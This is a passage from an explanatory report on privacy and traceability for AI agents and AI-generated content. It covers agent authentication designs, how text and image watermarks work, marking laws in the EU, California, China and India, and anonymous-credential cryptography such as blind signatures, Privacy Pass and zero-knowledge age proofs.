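Requiring some identification makes more sense when an agent spends money, changes someone's records or contacts a stranger. Chan and colleagues also thought IDs were most warranted for systems that make payments or contact people. Even then, a service may not need the user's name. The 12 people the teacher's agent wrote to would benefit from knowing that an agent had written the message, and from a way to report the agent to a company that could shut it down.

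### The six questions

The six questions that came out of South Korea's real-name rule and similar cases have different answers for the three designs described above.

| Question | Web Bot Auth | OAuth token for user and agent | Public register of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the link to a name? | The company that runs the agent, if it knows its customer | The login service, and the website if it knows the account holder | The institution that checked the owner's identity |
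| Who can force it open? | A court with power over that company | A court with power over either of them | A court with power over that institution |
| How long does it last? | As long as the company keeps its records | As long as anyone keeps the logs, even after the token expires | The link between owner and agent is permanent |
| Who cannot comply? | People who run their own agents and have nobody to vouch for them | People without an accepted account | People without accepted identity documents |
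| Does lacking proof count against someone? | Yes, if sites block or slow unsigned agents | Only where the action needs an account | Yes, if other agents refuse to deal with unregistered ones |
| Does it stop the harm? | It exposes careless companies, but attackers can leave requests unsigned | It limits what an honest user's agent can do, but not an intruder | It makes swapped programs and stolen agents detectable, but not paid stand-ins |

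The public register is the most dangerous of the three for the teacher. It doesn't contain her name, but anyone could see which agents belong to the same owner. If her neighbours recognised one of her agents because it books her children's dental appointments, they could find the one that collects videos of soldiers. Deleting the agent wouldn't help, because the record would stay.

Web Bot Auth reveals the least to the video site. If a company runs agents for millions of people, its signature leaves the teacher in a very large anonymity set. But the company may know much more about her than any single site does, including her instructions, the sites her agent visited and the card she paid with. Someone who obtains those records could identify her without matching them to other data.

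She could avoid this by running an agent on her own computer. No company would then hold a complete record of its work, but no company would sign its requests either. She could sign them with her own key, but sites would have no reason to trust it, and if she used it repeatedly it would become a pseudonym. Sites that admit only recognised agents would therefore turn hers away. To get in without a company's signature, her agent would have to prove that it belongs to a large group of approved agents without revealing which one it is. The anonymous tokens described in a later section are meant for this.

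## Signed and watermarked AI outputs

Only the services that check an agent's credential see it, but the text and pictures a model produces reach people who never dealt with the model or its user. Governments now want those outputs to carry marks too. A mark may show only that an AI system made the output, or it may show which account requested it.

Suppose the soldier who filmed the Papuan beating asks a chatbot to write the letter he sends with the video. If the letter's mark identifies only the chatbot, he could be any of its millions of users. If the mark contains his account number, it links the letter to him. Some marks instead contain a number for the individual output. Readers learn nothing about him from that number, but the chatbot company can find his account if it kept a record of which account received each output.

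Companies usually mark pictures with metadata called Content Credentials. Text loses such metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so companies hide a watermark in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, software makes the choice using a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Because those words keep changing, the software picks "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, and readers don't notice the watermark.

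In a simplified version, the key and the preceding words mark a fresh half of the possible words as favoured at each position. Someone writing without the model picks favoured words about 50% of the time, while a model that uses the key for its free choices might pick them 70% of the time. The detector uses the key to work out which words were favoured at each position, then counts how many of them the text contains. A 200-word passage by a person would contain 140 or more favoured words by chance about once in 130 million passages. A 50-word passage would reach the same 70% about once in 300.

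Real detectors use finer scores, but they still need a fair amount of text. The European Union's code of practice on marking requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. The watermark is weaker where only one word is right. Anthropic's examples include the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* and the answer to 2 + 2. Much computer code leaves equally little choice.

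If Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, almost every word is still the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. Running that translation through another company's translator changes the words again and removes the watermark. Rewriting the text with a model that has no watermark also removes it, although the researcher Raschka notes that the text may get worse.

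A detected mark shows that Claude probably handled the text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A missing mark shows very little about whether Claude was involved.

### What Anthropic's mark reveals

Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. An outsider could partly test this by repeatedly prompting the model from two accounts to write the same few words. The same key should push both accounts towards the same next word, so if one kept getting "grey" and the other "overcast", the mark would differ between accounts.

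Even if the watermark contains no user information, investigators can use it to identify which company's records to search for the letter's wording. If the soldier used Fable 5, the 30 days of data that Anthropic keeps could lead them to his account and end his anonymity.

Access to the detector is uneven too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, universities and European civil society groups, and for businesses that must check their own output, so a student can't check an essay before a university does. Users must also send the text to Anthropic and accept a result they can't verify, as a complaint on Tsai's blog (2026) points out. A newsroom that has received a leaked letter may not want to send it to Anthropic.

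### Giving the mark an account number

A company with 134 million accounts needs 27 bits to tell them apart, because 2^27 is 134,217,728. It could give each account its own watermark key and test an anonymous letter against every key. The author's key would fit 70% of the words, as before. A wrong key would usually fit about half, but with so many keys, some would fit more by luck.

| Length of the letter | Chance that a given wrong key fits 70% or more | Wrong accounts expected to fit |
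|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1 in 300 | about 440,000 |
| 100 words | 1 in 25,000 | about 5,300 |
| 200 words | 1 in 130 million | about 1 |
| 300 words | 1 in 600 billion | about 0.0002 |

A 200-word letter is therefore long enough to show that the company's model wrote it, but would leave about two possible accounts. A 300-word letter would almost always leave only the right account. A factual or edited letter would have to be longer.

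The company could also write the number into the text. It might split the 27 bits into nine groups of three, each with eight possible values. The key assigns every word to a group, and the group's value decides which words are favoured there. The detector tries all eight values for each group, 72 tests in total, and keeps the best fit for each. But a 200-word letter has only about 22 words per group, so at least one group is likely to come out wrong.

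Researchers reduce these mistakes by adding redundant data, as compact discs do to survive scratches. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues embedded 20 bits, enough to identify about a million accounts, in 200-token texts. They recovered all 20 bits from 97.6% of the texts, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method. Twenty-seven bits would need a somewhat longer text for the same reliability.

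Although a 2.4% failure rate is good in a laboratory test, it is poor for police work. If police traced 1,000 letters this way, they would get no account number or the wrong one for about 24 of them. The company could make account numbers 37 bits long, so that only about one in a thousand possible numbers belonged to a user. Most errors would then produce an unassigned number. But longer numbers require longer texts, and they don't help when someone frames a user by assembling a threat from passages that user has published.

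A watermark can hold far more data in an image than in text. Stable Signature, a method published in 2023 by researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria, hides 48 bits in each generated image, enough to give 281 trillion accounts a unique identifier.

### The yellow dots on printed pages

Printer makers began adding tiny yellow dots to colour pages decades ago, to help governments catch counterfeiters. In 2005 the EFF decoded the pattern on one line of Xerox printers. A 15-by-8 grid, repeated across the page, encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

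In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a printed classified report to the news site The Intercept, which published scans of it. Outside researchers read the printer's tracking dots in the scans and found its serial number and a print time of early morning on 9 May. A court sentenced Winner to five years and three months in prison.

The FBI's affidavit relied on the agency's own records, which showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them had been in email contact with The Intercept. The dots probably did not catch her, though people often say they did. Investigators already had a log of every print job, so they didn't need the dots. An AI company's conversation records resemble that log. An account number in an output would resemble the dots but be more precise, because colleagues share an office printer and usually don't share an AI account.

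The Intercept could have removed the dots by retyping the report. Retyping doesn't remove a text watermark, because the mark is in the words. An editor would have to paraphrase or describe the soldier's letter, and readers would lose his exact words.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the mark must convey |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies from 2 August 2026, with older systems given until 2 December | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
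| California AI Transparency Act | Applies from 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September | Provider, system, date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content |
| China's labelling measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number |
| India's amended Information Technology Rules | In force since 20 February 2026 | That the content is synthetic, with a unique identifier for the system that made it |

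None of these rules requires a mark to name the user. They differ in whether a mark may include a name and in how easily someone can trace it to a name.

The EU Act requires outputs to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. It does not require them to identify who used the system. The Commission published the details in a voluntary code in June (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign and follow the code are presumed to comply with the law. So far, 82 organisations have signed the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

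The code, as quoted by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, encourages signatories to add richer metadata but leave out privacy-sensitive information. If that information is strictly necessary or a user requests it, its inclusion must comply with data protection law, and the code recommends storing it separately from the AI label. A photographer can therefore have credit added on request, while other people's files carry only the label. According to Freshfields, the final code makes it optional for companies to log their outputs, whereas the first draft required logging "where necessary". This change protects users more than the metadata provisions do, because companies can choose not to keep records that might later be handed over.

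Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can easily meet that condition, but an underground newsletter whose editors can't give their names may find it hard to show that anyone holds editorial responsibility.

### California's two kinds of data

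California's original law separated system provenance data from personal provenance data. System provenance data described a file's authenticity or the device or service that made it, and could not reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data was personal information, or unique device or service information that could reasonably be associated with a user, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Companies had to offer a free tool for detecting their outputs, and the tool could not display personal provenance data.

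Senate Bill 1000, which the governor signed on 30 September, dropped the second term. The tool still must not show personal information unless the person expressly agrees. The company must first warn them that the information becomes permanent once they share the file and cannot be recalled from copies. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) explains that the exception is for people who want attribution.

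The consent rule limits what the company's tool displays, but another program that reads Content Credentials could still show a name stored in the file. The enacted text, as published by CalMatters (2026), also requires a unique identifier in every marked picture, video or recording, and it doesn't stop a company from keeping a private list that matches identifiers to accounts. A user can therefore be anonymous to everyone who checks the file but known to the company, or to a court that orders the company to look up the account.

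The bill also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, partly to cover people who modify open-source systems. Since the mark must name the provider, an individual developer who publishes an image tool may now have to put their name on everything other people make with it.

Another clause bars companies from requiring more personal information for access to an AI system than is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Read literally, it would forbid most of the identity checks AI companies now run on their users. The clause appears among rules about the checking tool, so a court may read it more narrowly.

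From 1 January 2027, a companion law, Assembly Bill 2713, will require large platforms to let users inspect a file's system provenance data, but not personal information (GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026). It will also ban them from knowingly stripping system provenance data or digital signatures where they can avoid it. The ban could hurt the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario, whose software put her name in a signed file, because the exception for personal information covers only what platforms must keep and show. To protect her, a platform would need software that can remove her name alone, since deleting the whole manifest would also delete its signature.

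WITNESS supported SB 1000 in a letter of 17 August, mainly because it wants marks to survive. Cropping or resizing a picture breaks its Content Credentials, and WITNESS (2026) found that this is one of the most common ways provenance disappears on major platforms. It asked the legislature to require AI systems to issue an updated mark, linked to the original, after each small edit, but the enacted law doesn't include this. WITNESS also wanted companies to cut off licensees who remove the marking function, but the final text lets them send a notice instead.

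Linked marks would help viewers trace a picture's history, but they would also keep the identifier attached after every crop, which puts users at risk if it can expose them. The letter doesn't discuss that risk, but in a statement on 11 November about its work in California and New York, WITNESS said that transparency rules must also protect privacy and security, especially for activists, journalists and human rights defenders. Transparency and privacy are compatible if the identifier can't be traced to the user, a choice California's law leaves to the company.

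### China and India

China's mark doesn't contain the user's name either, but it can usually be traced to them. Since 2023, providers of services that generate or alter media have had to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number, before letting them publish. A provider can therefore use its records to match the content number in a file to a verified person. Users may ask for output without a visible label, but the provider must then also keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

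India's rules cover pictures, video and sound, but not text. The identifier must point to the system that made the content, and platforms must not let users remove the identifier. Companies must also warn users that unlawful synthetic content may lead to their identity being disclosed, in accordance with the law, to a victim who complains. Routine editing and changes that improve accessibility are exempt, so a subtitled or cleaned-up recording doesn't automatically count as synthetic.

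The four systems use similar marks but leave users exposed to quite different degrees. The soldier would be safest under the European code, with a company that keeps no logs, and most exposed in China, where the company must know who he is before he can publish anything.

### Harm from a mark without a name

People who need help with language are the most likely to have their own ideas watermarked. A researcher who drafts a paper in Indonesian and has Claude translate it will get a marked paper, while a student who has Claude write an essay and then rewrites it thoroughly may end up with no mark. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* objects that a watermark doesn't show how much the AI contributed to the ideas, and Techdirt makes the same complaint on behalf of disabled writers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* notes that press releases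 written by people may also carry the mark.

For human rights work, translation is the most serious case. A witness statement that a teacher in Central Papua translates with Claude will carry the same mark as one that Claude invented. An official could truthfully say that the statement tested positive for AI. To answer him, the archive would have to keep the original recording, and the witness's voice on it could reveal who they are.

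People who speak through AI voice tools face a different problem. Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy group, told the legislature that marking these voices as synthetic would misdescribe words that people with conditions such as motor neurone disease had said themselves, and might reveal their disability. Lawmakers worried that an outright exemption would let others evade the rules. They exempted assistive systems only until January 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). After that, the mark must state whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. This corrects the false impression, but it also suggests in every file that the speaker has a disability, which is the disclosure the group feared.

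Genuine images can also carry an AI watermark. The Assembly committee notes that anyone can feed a real picture into an AI system and get it back almost unchanged, but watermarked. An officer who wanted to discredit the Papuan video could circulate such a copy, and every detector would correctly report the watermark. Even without this trick, people mistakenly called genuine footage AI-generated after the August 2026 floods in Nepal, as fact-checkers found.

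Visible labels can be misused in the same way. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, told the state Senate that people who trade in child abuse images had reportedly begun labelling real images "AI-generated", hoping that police would turn to other cases. The claim is second-hand, but the incentive to do this is obvious.

### The case for tracing outputs

Some victims of deepfakes need to know who made them. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. Websites that make such images received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake. The Assembly committee cites all three as reasons for marking AI content.

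If a boy uses AI to make a fake picture of a classmate, a mark identifying it as AI-generated helps her prove that it is fake, but doesn't tell her school who made it. If the picture also contained an account number, the AI company could identify him, and he might never have made the picture had he known that. This is the best argument for tracing, because the person responsible is often an amateur with an ordinary account who wouldn't think to remove a mark.

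As with identity checks, professionals are harder to catch. The committee observes that the apps behind school cases use open-source models, and their operators have no reason to add an account number that would help police. Fraud gangs can also run their own models, and screenshots or compression remove many watermarks. An account number would mostly identify users of mainstream services, including most people with good reasons for anonymity.

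A separate number for each output would help the girl as much as an account number would. Police could take the picture to the company with a court order, and the company could look up who made it. An account number acts as a pseudonym, so anyone able to read it could connect the picture with others from the same account. Strangers could not do this with a number unique to each output. The company could also delete its list matching numbers to accounts after, say, 90 days, and the numbers in old files would no longer identify anyone. It can't withdraw an account number from files already in circulation.

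### The six questions

The questions drawn from South Korea's real-name rule separate the three designs clearly.

| Question | Mark that identifies only the AI | Mark with an output number | Mark with an account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the link to a name? | Nobody through the mark, though conversation logs may have it | The AI company, if it keeps a list | The AI company, for as long as it knows its customer |
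| Who can force it open? | A court that can reach the logs | A court that can reach the list | A court, or anyone who reads the number and learns the holder's name elsewhere |
| How long does it last? | As long as the logs | Until the company deletes the list | As long as any copy of the file and the account record exist |
| Who cannot comply? | Developers without the means to add marks | The same | The same, and people who share an account |
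| Does lacking proof count against someone? | Having the mark does, for translated or assisted work | The same | The same, and a decoding error may accuse the wrong person |
| Does it stop the harm? | It exposes careless fakes but finds nobody | It can find amateurs who use mainstream services | It finds the same people, and exposes more of what they made |

The fifth question applies in reverse to watermarks. People who don't sign their footage may be suspected because it lacks a mark, but people who use AI for translation or speech are suspected because their output has one. A school or newsroom would remove much of that harm, without any change to the watermark, if it treated a detected watermark as a reason to ask how someone used AI and not as a finding against them.

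## Proving a fact without giving a name

Most of the designs so far leave somebody with a record that leads from an action back to a person, such as an AI company's list of which account received each picture or a login service's record of whose agent it let in. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), the cryptographer David Chaum described a credential in 1985 that leaves no such record. Its holder can prove that an issuer vouched for them, but neither the issuer nor the verifier can tell which holder gave the proof or connect one proof with another. A website that accepts these anonymous credentials can check that a visitor is allowed in without finding out who they are.

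Other methods give part of this protection. They differ in whether verifiers can link two uses of a credential and whether the issuer can recognise a use.

### Four ways to sign a picture

In March 2026 Paquin compared four ways of signing Content Credentials on these two points. The weakest is a pseudonymous certificate, which a photographer creates herself and uses for every picture. No issuer can trace her, but viewers can link all her pictures to each other, and nobody vouches for anything about her. Paquin thinks this suits only someone like the street artist Banksy, who wants credit for a body of work under an invented name.

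With one-use certificates, an issuer gives the camera a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't link two pictures by their signatures. Google's Pixel 10 phones do this for every photo from the built-in camera app. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google's server checks that a request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine app, but doesn't require a user account. The phone also signs its own timestamps using a protected clock, so the photographer doesn't leave an entry in a timestamp server's log, as described earlier. The clock works offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

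Lynch and Hanna say that not even Google can link a user's pictures. Paquin says that one-use certificates can't stop an issuer from recognising each certificate it issued. They disagree about policy more than mathematics, because Google's promise depends on its rule against logging IP addresses and similar details. If Google follows the rule, there will be no such log for a court to seize. But a government could order an issuer to start keeping logs, and a photographer couldn't tell.

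With BBS signatures, the issuer signs a list of facts about the holder once. Each time the holder needs to prove something, her software turns that signature into a new proof that shows only the facts she chooses. Paquin gives the example of a whistleblower who releases recordings signed with a company identity. Listeners can check that an employee signed them, but the company can't tell which one, even though it issued the credential. The current C2PA standard doesn't accept BBS signatures.

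The fourth method starts with an ordinary signature and certificate. Software then replaces them with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the file has a valid signature from a certificate that a trusted authority issued, and reveals nothing else. The proof hides the certificate's serial number, public key and dates. A newsroom could do this to a confidential source's video before publishing it, and viewers could still check that nobody had altered the file. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and the BBS one.

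| Method | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise a picture? | Does it fit the current C2PA standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | The original signature does, but current validators can't read the anonymised file |

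### Signing a token without seeing it

Blind signatures also keep an issuer from recognising what it signed. The user disguises a number, the issuer signs the disguised number, and the user removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen. RSA, a widely used signature method, allows this with fairly simple arithmetic.

Suppose an issuer's public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, and its private key is 27. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 27th power and divides by 55, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 55. The remainder should be the original number.

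1. The user picks a random number as her token, say 9, and a random blinding factor, say 2.
2. She multiplies the token by the cube of the blinding factor. 9 × 8 is 72, which leaves 17 when divided by 55, so she sends the issuer 17.
3. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a token, perhaps by looking at her passport or taking a payment. It then signs 17. The 27th power of 17 leaves 8, so it returns 8.
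4. She divides 8 by her blinding factor and gets 4, which is the issuer's signature on 9.
5. Later she gives a website the pair 9 and 4. The site cubes 4 to get 64, which leaves 9, so it accepts the token.

Step 4 works because signing reverses cubing. The issuer signed 9 times the cube of 2. Signing turned the cube of 2 back into 2, which she could divide out.

The issuer has seen 17 and 8, and the website has seen 9 and 4. Even if they compare records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together. A user with the token 2 and the blinding factor 31 would also have sent 17, because 2 × 31³ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. For every token that shares no factor with 55, some blinding factor leads to 17, so the issuer's record fits all those tokens equally well.

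Anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the private key from that, so real keys use much larger numbers, commonly 617 digits long.

### Limiting use without names

Blind signatures let a website limit how much each visitor does without knowing who the visitors are. Engineers developed Privacy Pass for this purpose in 2018. Cloudflare kept showing CAPTCHA puzzles on the websites it served to people who used Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. With Privacy Pass, a visitor solves one puzzle, receives a batch of tokens and uses one on each later visit. Each site records the tokens it has seen and refuses repeats. If the issuer gives each user 100 tokens an hour, nobody can make more than 100 visits an hour.

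Cloudflare found that signing one token takes 2.69 milliseconds of server time and about half a kilobyte of traffic, so a batch of 1,000 takes about 2.7 seconds and 500 kilobytes. In a newer design, the Anonymous Rate-limited Credential, the issuer signs once, which takes 1.35 milliseconds, and the user's software derives up to 1,000 unlinkable tokens from that signature. The website needs 0.74 milliseconds to check each of these tokens, compared with 0.04 for the older ones.

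Another design works like a prepaid card. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a customer who buys 1,000 credits from a service that charges for each request. When she spends 50, her software proves she has at least that many without showing her balance. The service cancels the old token and signs a new one for the remaining 950, and it can't recognise the new token when she next uses it. To show that the remaining balance isn't negative, the software breaks it into binary digits and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. The token takes up 192 bytes, and Cloudflare measured 1.9 kilobytes for each payment. A quantum computer could eventually forge these tokens, but it could not link a customer's past payments to each other.

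Apple already uses Privacy Pass to admit people to Private Cloud Compute, its servers for running AI models, without linking what they do there to their identity, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026). The Chrome browser uses it to hide internet addresses, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

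Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wants any website to be able to issue these tokens. It began designing a system for this, called PACT, with Cloudflare, Chrome and others at a workshop in May 2026. A site could vouch for people who have something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account. Other sites would accept its tokens and limit each visitor's use.

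But a token from a particular issuer reveals something about the person who holds it. If the teacher in Central Papua had a token from an email provider popular with activists, every site that saw it could guess at a link to activism. PACT would use a zero-knowledge proof that the token came from one of the issuers a site trusts, without showing which. The site then can't give visitors from a strict issuer a larger starting allowance than visitors from a lax one, so everyone starts with the allowance suited to the least strict issuer. It also can't easily tell which issuer is vouching for spammers. Mozilla proposes to score issuers by combining encrypted reports from many visitors, and acknowledges that the whole design still needs thorough security analysis.

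PACT could help the teacher, whose agent ran at home and had no company to sign its requests. The agent could carry her credential, and the video site could cap its searches and lower the cap if it misbehaved, without learning whose agent it was. Cloudflare's designs are currently less open because a website needs the issuer's secret key to check a credential, so a credential that Cloudflare issues works only on sites that use Cloudflare.

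### Proving one fact from an identity document

Unlike a rate limit, an age check depends on a fact about the visitor, which usually comes from a government. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, from ISRG, a non-profit that builds security software, describes a digital driving licence as a list of facts signed by the authority that issued it. With selective disclosure, the holder can show a website only one of these facts, such as her address. If the site only needs to know which country she lives in, the address reveals more than necessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show that a trusted authority signed a licence with an address in that country, without revealing anything else.

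Selective disclosure also allows tracking when the issuer's signature stays the same. Two websites that see the same signature can tell they have had the same visitor, and the issuer can recognise whose it is. According to *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's technical framework for digital identity wallets concludes that only zero-knowledge proofs can fully prevent tracking by issuers in these formats.

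BBS credentials would also prevent it, but governments would have to change how they sign documents. Phones are an obstacle too. To stop people copying a credential to another device, issuers tie it to a key in a protected chip, which must sign each time the credential is used. In practice those chips support only ECDSA, an older signature method. *ECDSA-PoP* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, gives this as a key reason why the first EU wallets rely on batches of one-use credentials. Like the Pixel 10's certificates, those credentials stop websites from linking visits, but the issuer can still trace them. *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) notes that every EU country must offer a wallet by the end of 2026.

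Researchers have therefore designed zero-knowledge proofs for documents signed with ECDSA. The best known is Longfellow, which Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google described in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024). eID Privacy's *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025) compared it with Crescent, a system by Microsoft researchers, for possible use in Switzerland's electronic ID. Kaviani and Setty's *Vega* (2026) describes a newer system of the same name.

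| System | One-time preparation | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow | None | 1.17 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro phone | 0.68 seconds | About 300 KB |
| Crescent | 20 to 140 seconds per credential on a workstation | About 1 second | Under 1 second | Up to 15 KB |
| Vega | None per credential | 0.09 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 108 KB |

The figures come from different machines and slightly different tasks, so they are better for judging rough scale than for ranking the systems. Longfellow's time covers a complete check, including the holder's age, the phone's signature and whether anyone has cancelled the credential. In *Crescent*, Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha (2024) report proof times of tens of milliseconds after preparation. Crescent also needs a file of up to 1.1 gigabytes, which someone trustworthy has to generate, because anyone who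 kept the secrets used to make it could forge proofs.

Two years ago speed was a serious objection to these systems, but phone users will barely notice a one-second delay. Security takes longer to establish than speed. Three reviews of Longfellow found no flaw in its proof method. Frigo and colleagues, who are promoting a rival system, criticise Vega because its security proof lacks a traditional component. Governments will also have to move to signatures that quantum computers can't break. On a Mac with an M4 chip, Longfellow took 17 milliseconds to prove possession of an ECDSA signature and 858 milliseconds for a quantum-resistant one.

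Google released Longfellow's code in July 2025 as part of a partnership with Sparkasse, the German savings banks, to support age checks in the EU (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). The EU plans to include Longfellow as an experimental feature in its specifications for age verification. ISRG has written its own version, which its partners plan to add to a European wallet.

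A chatbot company that accepted such proofs could confirm that a customer was an adult without getting her name or portrait, both of which the current model checks collect. But because a proof of age takes only a second, a website that would hesitate to collect passports might ask every visitor for one, and people without an accepted wallet would then lose access to many more sites.

### One credential per person

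An age proof does not stop one adult from opening a thousand accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a tax authority, gives each person at most one. To get one, a person has to do something an AI system can't do online, such as appear in person or have a document that required appearing in person to get.

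The holder joins each service under a pseudonym that works only there. Her software can create it by hashing a secret in the credential together with the service's name, and it adds a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. A credential always produces the same pseudonym on a given service, so she can't join twice with it, and the service can ban her without knowing who she is. Her pseudonyms on different services look unrelated, and the issuer can't trace them to her even if it cooperates with those services.

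Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person only one credential. A single issuer could stop abuse more effectively, but it would have dangerous power over who can take part online. More issuers mean more accounts per person. If each person could get credentials from five issuers, the companies that copied Claude's answers could have run their 24,000 accounts with 4,800 recruits.

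The credential doesn't show who is typing, because its holder could hand the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect people to do this openly, to show that an agent works for a real person. The limit reduces how many accounts a fraudster can run, but each of those accounts can still be used for fraud.

### Asking an AI model without an account trail

Chatbot companies normally tie every question to an account because they need to know who has paid. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) proposed using partially blind signatures to prove payment instead. With these signatures, the signer can see an agreed part of the message, such as an expiry date, but not the random part that makes each token unique. The company would know that a valid customer was asking, but not which one.

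Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan founded the Open Anonymity Project, which aims at the same result. Its creators call this result "unlinkable inference" in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. The project combines blind signatures with intermediary servers, according to Augmented Mind's *Ken Liu*. Without an intermediary, a user's internet address could connect the questions again.

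Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose a prepaid system that also punishes cheating. In their example, a user deposits $100 in digital currency and makes 500 queries, each reserving up to 20 cents. The company can't connect the queries to the deposit or to each other. If a query costs only 5 cents, the company signs a refund for the other 15, which the user can spend on later queries. After 500 such queries, the refunds add up to $75, enough to cover the reserves for another 375 queries.

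Each query uses a numbered ticket, and a user who reuses a ticket reveals her secret key. For each ticket, her software creates a different straight line whose starting height is the key. Each query discloses one point on the line, and the question determines which point. Suppose the key is 7 and the line for this ticket rises by 5 at each step. Her first question discloses the point at step 2, where the height is 17. Many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't give away the key. If she reuses the ticket for another question, she discloses a second point, say at step 4, where the height is 27. Anyone can then calculate that the line rises by 5 at each step and starts at 7, and use that key to claim her deposit.

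The user also puts down a second deposit, which the company can destroy if she asks for something forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. The company can't keep this money, so it gains nothing by inventing violations. Crapis and Buterin want the company to record each penalty publicly so that others can check whether there are suspiciously many. But a user whose deposit was wrongly destroyed might have to reveal her identity to dispute the penalty.

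A former Hugging Face engineer replied to the proposal that a server could also group one user's questions by the length of each answer, the time it takes and the size of the refund. Servers answer faster when they have recently processed the same opening text, which can show that two requests share a context. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, at an extra cost of roughly 20 to 40%. According to another reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, the deposit is public. An investigator could trace a user's deposit through an exchange that checked her identity when she bought the currency. This would show that she uses the service but not what she asks.

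Suppose the Papuan soldier asks a chatbot about a restaurant near his base on Monday and how to remove a video's location on Friday. An ordinary account links the two questions, but with unlinkable payment the company can't tell that the same person asked both unless something in the second one identifies him.

### What the words give away

A payment system can't hide what a user writes. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, April 2026) describes how identifying a writer used to require custom code and now takes only a short typed request. The journalist Kelsey Piper had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise her from short passages, but she has published a great deal that a model can compare them with. A teacher who has never published anything is harder to recognise by style, but her questions may still identify her if they mention her village, her school and a detainee's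 name.

People are bad at noticing such clues. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from pieces of text, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. A user who trusts the anonymous payment system may be less careful about what she writes and reveal more than she would from an account in her own name.

Running a model on her own computer would also keep the words private. According to one reply to Crapis and Buterin, hardware for a leading model costs about $50,000, so most people would have to use a smaller one. A smaller model may be good enough to translate a statement, and someone in the teacher's position may find the privacy worth a weaker translation.

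### Small groups

Anonymous credentials hide a person only among others who could have given the same proof. Suppose a news agency has 300 photographers and gives each a credential that proves only that they work for it. A signed picture from Central Papua could then have come only from the photographers who were there. If the agency sent four, 2 bits of uncertainty remain about who took it, and anyone with the agency's travel bookings knows the four names. Agencies could share a credential that proves only that the holder works for one of 50 news organisations, but viewers would learn less about whom they were trusting.

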